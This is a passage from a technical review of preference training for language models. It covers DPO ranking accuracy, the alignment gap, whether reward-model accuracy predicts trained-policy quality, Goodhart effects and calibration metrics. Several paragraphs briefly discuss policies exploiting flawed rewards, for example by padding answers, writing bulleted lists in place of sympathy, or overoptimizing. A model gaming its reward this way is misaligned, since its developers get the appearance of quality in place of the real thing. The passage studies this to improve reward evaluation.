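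They then resampled the responses into large collections and compared the averages. The Pearson correlation between average log-likelihood and average reward was −0.93.

This reversal can occur even when the reward has no fault. At the optimum, the trained policy's log-likelihood for a response equals the base policy's log-likelihood plus the reward divided by β, minus a constant. Over a large enough collection of responses sampled from the trained policy, the average trained log-likelihood settles near a value that depends only on the policy. A collection with a higher average base log-likelihood therefore has to have a lower average reward. Tan and colleagues prove that large collections follow this trade-off with high probability, and they reproduced it in an artificial example with 1,000 items, where the correlation was 0.43 for single items and −0.92 for collections.

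Batch averages of likelihood and reward can conflict almost completely even when the two tend to agree on individual responses. Comparing responses to the same prompt, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### When agreement is a shared mistake

Policies and reward models often learn from similar text and from people with similar tastes, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies one shared source of error as typicality bias, annotators' systematic preference for familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer responses to which base models assign high likelihood, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward that fits these preferences perfectly will have the same bias.

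The policy, the reward and the gold preferences may all rank a conventional answer above an equally good unusual one. If they do, comparing any two of them won't reveal a problem, even though training on such a reward makes the model's answers less varied.

*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that language models used as judges overrated likely text and underrated unlikely text on two tasks, describing structured data and correcting grammar. If such a judge supplies the preferences, some of the agreement between likelihood and reward comes from this bias.

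Preference training doesn't necessarily strengthen a model's preference for predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from their base versions through preference training, and had every version judge pairs of stories written by the other family. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the study can't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. These were small models judging fiction, so the result may not carry over to reward models for other tasks.

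Shared mistakes limit what conflict-based labelling can achieve. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses an idealised version of the problem in which feedback is biased on a small share of prompts and a flag marks some of them. Suppose 5% of prompts are biased, and conflict flags 80% of the biased prompts and 20% of the sound ones. By the paper's formula, about 17% of the flagged prompts are biased. That is more than three times the rate from random selection, so the flag helps, but most of the labels still go to sound prompts.

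In Gaikwad's analysis, missed prompts slow the search. If the flag catches 80% of the biased prompts, the search takes at least 1.25 times as long. This assumes that the learner can learn what it needs to know about the missed prompts from the ones the flag catches. Shared mistakes break that assumption, because the missed prompts are those where the policy and the reward make the same error, and labeling more conflicts won't reach them. To find them, developers would have to use part of the labeling budget on a random sample of prompts where the two rankings agree, with judges who don't share the bias.

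## Does a policy that ranks responses badly have a bad reward?

A policy that ranks responses badly does not necessarily have a bad reward. Gold labels can show that a policy has put two responses in the wrong order, but not why. The policy may have inherited the order from its base policy, and a correct reward may have been too weak to reverse it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) first measured the problem systematically in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, and found that most language models trained on preferences rank responses little better than chance.

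### Two accuracies that are easy to confuse

Policy ranking accuracy compares the policy's own likelihoods with the gold preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a second accuracy, which can be high when policy ranking accuracy is low.

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward, β × (log policy − log base policy) plus a constant, and puts that into the Bradley-Terry formula. If "gap" means the log-likelihood of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

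loss = −log σ(β × (policy's gap − base policy's gap))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The rearranged expression is the *implicit reward*. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which training has raised the preferred response's likelihood *relative to* the rejected one's.

Suppose the base policy favours the rejected response by 20 nats and training cuts this to 10. The implicit reward now orders the pair correctly, but the policy still doesn't. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses may lose probability while their ratio improves. Chen and colleagues consider policy ranking accuracy more important in practice because the model's answers come from the policy, not from its ratio to the base policy.

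### What the measurements found

Most of the preference-tuned models that Chen and colleagues tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On the test portion of HH-RLHF, every model they list, tuned or not, scored between 49% and 53% by likelihood per token and between 45% and 47% by total likelihood, which penalises long responses. Preference training made almost no difference; Tulu-2-7B, for example, scored 51.8% per token before DPO and 51.4% after. The main exception was a synthetic dataset on which several models exceeded 90%.

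The 60% figure doesn't apply to every dataset. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and Chen and colleagues counted a success only if the policy ranked all four in the right order. Random ordering would succeed about 4% of the time, and the models succeeded 1% to 4% of the time.

Newer models can score higher, but training still may not add much. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained models on rankings of five responses, then tested them on new prompts by ranking responses by likelihood per token. A version of DPO for whole rankings raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 67.9% to 68.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 48.6% to 52.2% for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. One of the five responses came from a much weaker model and had an average rank of 4.64 before the researchers filtered the data, so a policy that always put that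 response last and guessed the rest would get about 66%, close to the 7B model's score.

Preference training doesn't always lead to low ranking accuracy. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports higher accuracy for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On UltraFeedback pairs like those used in training, DPO reached 65% to 82%, depending on the model. SimPO, which leaves the base policy out of its loss and uses likelihood per token, reached 78% to 84%.

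On RM-Bench, a harder test, the same DPO models averaged 53% to 56% accuracy. They were right about 90% of the time when the better response also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% of the time when it had the worse style, so they were following style rather than guessing. They could have learned to do this from their original training text or from preference data that rewarded style, and only the second would be a reward error.

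### How a wrong order survives a falling loss

Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues gives the loss at which DPO corrects a pair. Let c be the base policy's log-likelihood for the rejected response minus its log-likelihood for the preferred one. The policy orders the pair correctly exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(β × c)

The policy's order changes when its gap reaches zero. The base policy's gap is −c, so the loss at that point is −log σ(β × (0 + c)). Widening the policy's gap beyond zero only lowers the loss.

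Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.69, because the policy starts as a copy of the base policy. With β at 0.1, the loss has to fall this far:

| c, in nats | Loss at which the order becomes correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

If the preference label in the middle row is right and training improves the policy's gap by 10 nats, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. But the policy still makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one.

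A gap of 20 nats is not unusual for whole responses. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gaps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a preference dataset and found a standard deviation of 47 nats. They also note that DPO pushes less hard on a pair as its gap improves. In the example, the push has fallen to about a quarter of its initial strength by the time the order changes.

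Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs to see how often training corrects a wrong ranking. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, when the held-out loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the policy widened gaps that already had the right sign. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Unfamiliar prompts can't explain the failure, because the model had trained on these pairs.

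### How accurate could the policy be?

Incomplete training is only part of the explanation, since even the optimal policy can keep the base policy's wrong order, as in the earlier examples with β. Chen and colleagues express the size of the correction through the share p of people who prefer the better response. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

optimal policy's gap = base policy's gap + log(p/(1 − p)) / β

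With β at 0.1 and p at 75%, the second term is 11 nats. In the example above, this reduces the base policy's error from 20 nats to 9, so the optimal policy still makes the rejected response about 8,000 times as likely as the preferred one. If 90% of people prefer the better response, the second term is 22 nats, and the optimal policy makes the better response more likely. Haldar and colleagues extend this to whole rankings by showing that the optimal policy ranks every response correctly if β is small enough to correct every neighbouring pair that the base policy misorders.

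The *idealised ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs that the optimal policy would order correctly. Chen and colleagues call the distance between this and the measured accuracy the *alignment gap*. They calculated it on a dataset in which four people had judged each pair. They didn't know the β behind every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. These are the measured accuracies and the median idealised ones:

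| Model | Measured, per token | Idealised, per token | Measured, total | Idealised, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |

The idealised values are probably too high. When all four people agreed, Chen and colleagues set p to about 99.9%, since 100% would make the correction infinite. At a β of 0.1, that adds 69 nats to the gap. But if only 80% of people prefer a response, four people will still all choose it 41% of the time, and setting p to 80% would add 14 nats.

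One of the paper's results is also hard to reconcile with the formula. For Zephyr's total likelihoods, the lowest idealised accuracy is 90%, which must come from the largest β, 10. At that value, even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds of the preferred response. Zephyr's base policy ordered 41.5% of pairs correctly, so for the idealised accuracy to reach 90%, the base policy would have to misorder nearly half of all pairs by less than a factor of two, which is very unlikely for whole responses.

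Yang and colleagues get a much lower ceiling. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1, they calculate that the optimal policy would keep the wrong order on 45.5% of pairs. The reward's average correction was only 0.20 nats, far smaller than the 47-nat spread of the base policy's gaps. However, that correction corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that people prefer the better response only 50.5% of the time. The scores evidently weren't on a scale that represents people's preferences.

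A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured follow a bell curve, and keep β at 0.1:

| Share of people who prefer the better response | Idealised accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 54.5% |
| 75% | 63% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

For the same base policy, an optimal policy's ranking accuracy can therefore be close to chance or close to perfect, depending on how strong the preferences are. The low measured accuracies are real, but they don't show how much better an optimal policy would have done.

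### When ranking improves and answers get worse

Chen and colleagues also compared policy ranking accuracy with *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. They had GPT-4 compare 500 answers from Pythia 2.8B with the base policy's at successive stages of DPO training. Both measures rose early on, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Test loss was still falling then, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain why the two diverged.

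Ranking accuracy is measured on the fixed responses in the dataset, while win rate depends on what the policy now writes. Suppose the log-likelihood of a preferred response falls from −100 to −110 and that of the rejected response falls from −80 to −115. The order is now correct and the loss is low, but the policy has become less likely to write either one. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may have no preference judgements in the training data. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening such gaps too far damages the writing ability the model acquired before preference training.

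They tested the base policy's role by multiplying its gap in the loss by factors between 0 and 2. At factors of 1.25 or more, which strengthen the base policy's influence, accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Deng and colleagues also saw the two rise and fall together when they varied the main setting of their method on Llama-3-8B.

Even without a reversal, ranking accuracy poorly predicts the size of an improvement. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with two versions of their method. The version that ordered 56.6% of pairs correctly beat the base model's answers 70% of the time, while the version that ordered 55.4% correctly beat them 81% of the time.

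### Separating a bad reward from other causes

Low policy ranking accuracy can come from a base policy that strongly prefers the wrong responses, a β too large for the reward to overcome those preferences, or training that stopped short of the optimum. Differences in response length and errors in the gold labels can also lower it.

Another cause, which Wills and colleagues analyse, is that people's preferences may not fit any set of scores. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model requires 90% to prefer A to C. Real preferences may not follow this pattern, and a larger model can't fix the mismatch. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong.

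Measuring three things on the same pairs narrows the possibilities. One is reward accuracy. Another is how often the *change* in log-likelihood since the base policy follows the reward's order. The third is policy ranking accuracy, which is low in all of these cases:

| Reward agrees with gold labels | Change in likelihood follows reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Usually | Reward error, or unreliable gold labels |
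| Usually | Rarely | Training has not fitted the reward |
| Usually | Usually | The base policy's order has survived |

DPO has no separate reward to check, so the equivalent of the first measurement is to have independent judges relabel a sample of the training pairs. If the judges agree with the original labels, something other than the labels is probably causing the low accuracy.

A controlled experiment would vary the base policy and the reward separately. Yang and colleagues varied only the base policy. They damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of a dataset, then ran preference training on the rest with the original labels. The damaged base policies ranked 53%, 57% and 60% of pairs wrongly. After training with their own method, which adds a margin to counteract the base policy's errors, the damaged models had length-adjusted win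 rates of 24% to 28%, compared with 34% for the undamaged model trained with the same method. A worse base policy can therefore hurt the result even when the labels are unchanged, although the damaged models also had less data left for preference training.

The experiment also needs runs that train the same base policies on a reward with a known error, such as a bonus for length. Pairing a sound or damaged base policy with a sound or flawed reward gives four runs, which should all use the same prompts, β and amount of training. If a damaged base policy trained on a sound reward ends up with the same ranking accuracy as a sound base policy trained on a flawed reward, that accuracy can't be used to identify the flawed reward. A useful check would have to distinguish the two rewards whichever base policy the training started from.

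## Does agreement between the reward and gold preferences predict the trained policy?

A reward that agrees better with gold preferences usually produces a better policy. Agreement predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well, but it predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well, and sometimes barely at all when the reward models being compared are already decent.

Studies of this question use correlation in two ways that are easy to confuse. Reward accuracy and Kendall's tau measure how well one reward model orders responses to the same prompt. Researchers then optimise a policy against each of several reward models and correlate the models' accuracies with the quality of the resulting policies. A correlation of 0.75 *across reward models* means that the more accurate models tended to give better policies. This can happen even if none of them exceeded 60% accuracy.

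### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) replaced human judges with reward models, as Gao and colleagues had done. The study fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each model. Each model served as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations.

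The prompts came from RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. The researchers optimised the policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against each reward model by best-of-n sampling with n at 1,280, and separately by PPO with no KL penalty. They graded each result by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

outcome = (gold score with proxy − gold score of base policy) / (gold score with gold reward − gold score of base policy)

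An outcome of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold reward, and 0 means the policy didn't improve. Wen and colleagues call this a measure of "regret", although higher values are better.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for 0.753, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

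A developer mostly wants to know whether the most accurate reward model will give the best policy. Wen and colleagues scored the most accurate model 1 if it gave the best policy, 1/2 if it gave the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Choosing at random among nine proxy reward models would average 0.31.

These numbers are not very precise. In an appendix, the researchers varied the KL penalty in PPO. The run with no penalty gave a Spearman correlation of 0.484, although the main experiment gave 0.610 with the same setting. A penalty of 0.1 raised the correlation to 0.627 but lowered the score for choosing the best reward model to 0.375, only slightly better than chance. So accuracy can predict the overall order of the policies reasonably well and still be a poor way to choose the best one.

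Randomly flipped labels are also a fairly benign error. If a developer flips fewer than half of the labels, the majority label for any pair stays the same, so the flips mostly add noise rather than teaching the reward model to favour padding, for example. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results noticeably less well than when they varied only the size of the reward model. They suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data may have been too similar in accuracy.

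### Which responses make a good test

The quality of the test responses affected the correlation more than their source did. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive tests paired a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO optimises harder, so the policy soon produces mostly good responses and the reward has to distinguish among them.

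Testing on the policy's own responses had mixed results. With responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.644 for best-of-n, the lowest among the four models used to generate responses, and 0.648 for PPO, the highest. These differences are small compared with the variation between test samples. The responses also came from the policy before training, so the experiment doesn't show how useful on-policy samples from later stages would be.

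For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with outcomes on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Under PPO, the correlation with outcomes on mathematics was 0.145 for accuracy on mathematics prompts and 0.313 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because they all update the same policy. Rewording the test prompts also steadily weakened the correlation for PPO, but had less effect on best-of-n.

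Using five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly:

| Measure of agreement | Correlation with best-of-n outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's rho, five responses | 0.664 | 0.680 |

Without ties, tau and accuracy are the same measure on different scales, so they must rank the reward models identically. Tau's small lead over accuracy must therefore come from ties or details of the calculation, and is not evidence that tau is a better measure. Having more comparisons per prompt helps, but how much depends on the cost of labels. With a fixed number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts. With a fixed number of simulated human comparisons, the extra responses still helped for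 best-of-n but made little difference for PPO.

### How much of the gain is real?

A reward that is right 75% of the time may deliver only half of the improvement it appears to. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing responses with high proxy rewards then partly selects for lucky noise. Measured from the average, the expected gold score is a fixed share of the proxy reward:

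real share = variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

This is known as the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. Wen and colleagues worked out the link between this share and accuracy numerically, but a standard result for bell curves gives it directly:

real share = sin²(π × tau / 2)

| Accuracy | Tau | Real share of the gain |
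|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 35% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 90% |

In this model the gold score grows more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. The best-of-n experiments partly match this. The gold score hardly dropped for any proxy, however large n was, when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. But when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped, the gold score eventually declined for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

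Independent Gaussian noise can't produce that decline. At the top of those proxies' rankings, higher rewards must have gone to worse responses. An accuracy averaged over all pairs gives this reversal little weight, because few pairs come from the top. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes a "harm-aware" accuracy that weights errors by their effect on training, and reports that it usually predicts the policy better, although the correlation can still be weak.

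### Ranking responses or ranking models?

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used it to compare policies trained with nine different reward models. Each reward model scored the same 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, keeping everything else the same. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in September 2024.

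The researchers compared the resulting ratings with many test scores for the reward models. The best predictor was accuracy on an earlier set of human votes on answers from 20 well-known language models. Spearman and Kendall correlations on the same data barely predicted the ratings.

Frick and colleagues calculated those two statistics by using each reward model's preferences to rank the 20 language models, then comparing that ranking with the one from human votes. The statistics therefore didn't measure how the reward models ordered responses to a prompt. On individual pairs of responses, Kendall's tau is a rescaling of accuracy, which was the measure that worked best. So the experiment favours rank agreement between responses and counts against rank agreement between language models.

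Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models better than any of the other eight reward models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. But it matched only 56.6% of the individual votes, the lowest accuracy of the nine, and its policy was rated 1,173, slightly below the untrained Llama's 1,178. Each language model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons, so many of the reward model's mistakes about single answers can cancel out in that language model's average, but DPO trains on the individual pairs, including the mistaken ones.

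The evidence that accuracy predicts the trained policy is weaker than it first appears. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the policies' ratings. The correlation calculated from only the published overall accuracies and ratings is 0.71, and it depends heavily on two related reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which scored highest on both measures. Among the other seven models, it is 0.28. The ratings of the four lowest-rated policies were within four points of one another, and each had a margin of error of about ten points.

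Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores on its weaker categories of prompts predicted its policy's performance better than its average score did. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any category. Scores on RewardBench, the older test, correlated negatively with the ratings of these policies, even though the researchers had chosen the reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores.

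### The same reward models under best-of-n and PPO

The clearest evidence that the optimisation method matters comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which used the same reward models with both methods. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

In the best-of-n experiment, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the results. The researchers chose a fairly weak policy because stronger models often answered correctly in most of their 16 attempts, which left the reward models little to choose between.

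They then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. The policy's average score before training, on the tests used for PPO, was 54.1:

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-n result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine based on Tulu and trained on suitable prompts | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones based on Tulu | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
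| Two based on Tulu but trained only on different prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the Spearman correlation between benchmark score and result is 0.79 for best-of-n and −0.04 for PPO. The Pearson correlation for PPO is 0.72, but this is due to the three weak models, one of them an extreme outlier. The benchmark can therefore identify reward models that are too poor to use. Among the nine in the top row, however, it did not predict PPO results. The model with the lowest benchmark score of the nine led to a policy with 60.2 points, and the one with the highest led to a policy with 59.8.

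The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best best-of-n results, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. A lower KL penalty didn't close the gap. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT are different fine-tunes of the same base model, and Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the policy's own lineage.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters. These reward models could evidently judge the Tulu policy's ordinary responses, since they chose well among 16 of them. They may have failed on unusual responses that PPO made more common. Or their scores for different responses to the same prompt may have been too close together for PPO to learn from quickly. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the spread of these scores affects training.

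Best-of-n is easier to predict because it can only select responses that the base policy has already written. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for 16 responses. PPO has no such limit, and over many updates it can make rare responses common. A test on ordinary responses is weak evidence of the reward's accuracy on those rare responses.

For PPO, Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint, so the table also wouldn't show any later overoptimization.

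### Right for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can agree with people equally often and still reward different things. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write an explanation before naming the better of two responses. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

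Two existing models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written reasons, they scored 74.7% and 74.1%. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy by PPO, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on outside tests while the other improved. RRM-32B had given an unsound explanation for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

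A stricter alternative to ordinary accuracy counts a verdict only if it is correct and its explanation matches the main point of a reference explanation. Across the reward models tested, the Pearson correlation with the average quality of the trained policies was 0.366 for ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 for the stricter score.

That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The analysis appears to cover seven reward models, and without RRM-32B the correlations are about 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Ordinary accuracy worked quite well for the other six but missed the one reward model that caused a collapse, the case a developer would most want to catch.

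Two closer comparisons support the stricter score. Lai and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting points either to give the correct verdict or to give it with a matching explanation. On PPE-Preference, the human-preference test from Frick and colleagues, the two kinds were equally accurate, but they led to different policies:

| Size and training of reward model | Ordinary accuracy | Stricter score | Average policy score |
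|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, verdict only | 63.7% | 33.5% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdict and explanation | 63.6% | 41.4% | 59.7 |
| 14B, verdict only | 65.7% | 35.6% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and explanation | 65.7% | 48.1% | 61.7 |

The method doesn't work on most reward models, because they give only a number and no explanation to check. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the others matched them. Its judgements showed high agreement with human ones, but this was checked on only 53 examples.

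### Why the correlations differ so much

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how few reward models they compare. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses that are both generally good, but only one suits the particular user. The researchers correlated six reward models' accuracy on this test with their results in best-of-n and PPO, and found Spearman correlations of 0.257 and 0.371. Both were higher than for two earlier tests of personalisation. They describe the relationship as strong, but six reward models in random order would reach 0.371 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are reliable because each accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. Having that many pairs makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six data points.

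| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Judge of the policies | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.71 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n | Standard tests | 0.87 (Pearson) |
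| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Standard tests | −0.04 (Spearman) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-n | Language model | 0.26 (Spearman) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language model | 0.37 (Spearman) |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Standard tests | 0.37 (Pearson) |

The spread of the reward models' accuracies matters as much as the number of models. Suppose accuracy and policy quality have a correlation of 0.75 over a wide range of accuracies, with the points scattered evenly around a straight line. If a study covers only a third of that range, the correlation falls to about 0.35, although the underlying relationship is the same. The accuracies in Lai and colleagues' HelpSteer3 analysis run only from 73% to 76%, whereas Malik and colleagues included some reward models that were worse than guessing. A high correlation among very different reward models is therefore compatible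 with a low one among similar models, which are the kind developers usually choose between.

With seven reward models, a measured correlation of 0.366 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The studies that train policies by reinforcement learning are small because each additional reward model requires another training run. Best-of-n needs no training and can reuse the same sampled responses for every reward model, so Malik and colleagues could test 113.

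The choice of gold standard can also make a proxy look better than it is. Wen and colleagues' gold and proxy models started from the same language model and learned from the same preference pairs, apart from the flipped labels. If all ten models overrated long answers, a policy that learned to pad its answers would have received a high gold score. Human votes avoid that problem but have their own biases. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for the style of the answers, the correlations with their human-preference test fell slightly. This suggests that some of the test's predictive power came from style preferences that its voters shared with the people who judged the policies.

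## What do accuracy and calibration show that rank correlation does not?

Accuracy adds little to rank correlation, because both count the pairs of responses that a reward puts in the right order. Calibration also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which rankings discard. It measures whether a reward model is right about 88% of the preferences it predicts with 88% confidence, but a well-calibrated reward can still provide no useful signal for training a policy.

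### Which scores are probabilities?

A single Bradley-Terry reward score isn't a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, but the gap between two scores predicts one. The Plackett-Luce model extends this to several responses to one prompt:

probability that y is the best = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the responses)

Some reward models give a probability directly. A *verifier*, for example, can answer YES or NO to whether an attempt at a task succeeded. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. A policy's likelihood is also a probability, but it measures how likely the policy is to write the response rather than how likely the response is to be good.

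The term "calibrated reward" can be misleading here. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of the base policy's responses that a given response outscores. A response that outscores 90% of them gets 0.9, whether or not people like it. This value depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration in the usual sense.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

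To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the predictions into bins by predicted probability, usually ten, and compare each bin's average prediction with what happened:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

The Brier score is the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

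If the preferred response always comes first in preference data, the outcome is always 1, and only a model that predicts 100% every time can have an ECE of zero. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order, with outcomes 1 and 0. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports both ECE and the Brier score, but the preferred item always comes second in its data, so its calibration diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

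Suppose a reward model scores 100 pairs of responses with a gap of one point each, and people prefer the higher-scoring response in 73 of them. Here is what happens if we double every reward, or replace the model with one that always predicts 50%:

| | Tau | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.46 | 73% | 0 | 0.197 |
| Doubled rewards | 0.46 | 73% | 0.15 | 0.220 |
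| Always 50% | Undefined | No ranking | 0 | 0.250 |

Doubling the rewards raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, but the higher-scoring response still wins only 73% of the time. Tau and accuracy can't detect this overconfidence. The constant prediction has a perfect ECE even though it doesn't rank the responses. This is because each pair appears in both orders, which makes the prediction equal to the base rate. The Brier score penalises both faults but doesn't distinguish them, so it is best to report it with ECE and accuracy.

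Uniform overconfidence is easy to correct, since halving the doubled rewards restores the original predictions. Rescaling can't correct a wrong order, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number leaves their order unchanged.

### AUC is a ranking statistic

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. If there are no ties in score, 2 × AUC − 1 is Kendall's tau computed only on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response.

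Researchers often pool the responses to all prompts before computing AUC, which can give a useless reward a high AUC. Suppose a policy solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A verifier gives every attempt at an easy task 0.9 and every attempt at a hard task 0.1. Its pooled AUC is 0.90 and its ECE is zero. But it gives good and bad attempts at the same task the same score, so it doesn't help best-of-n or any training method that compares each reward with the average for the same prompt.

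### Two verifiers with the same best-of-n gain

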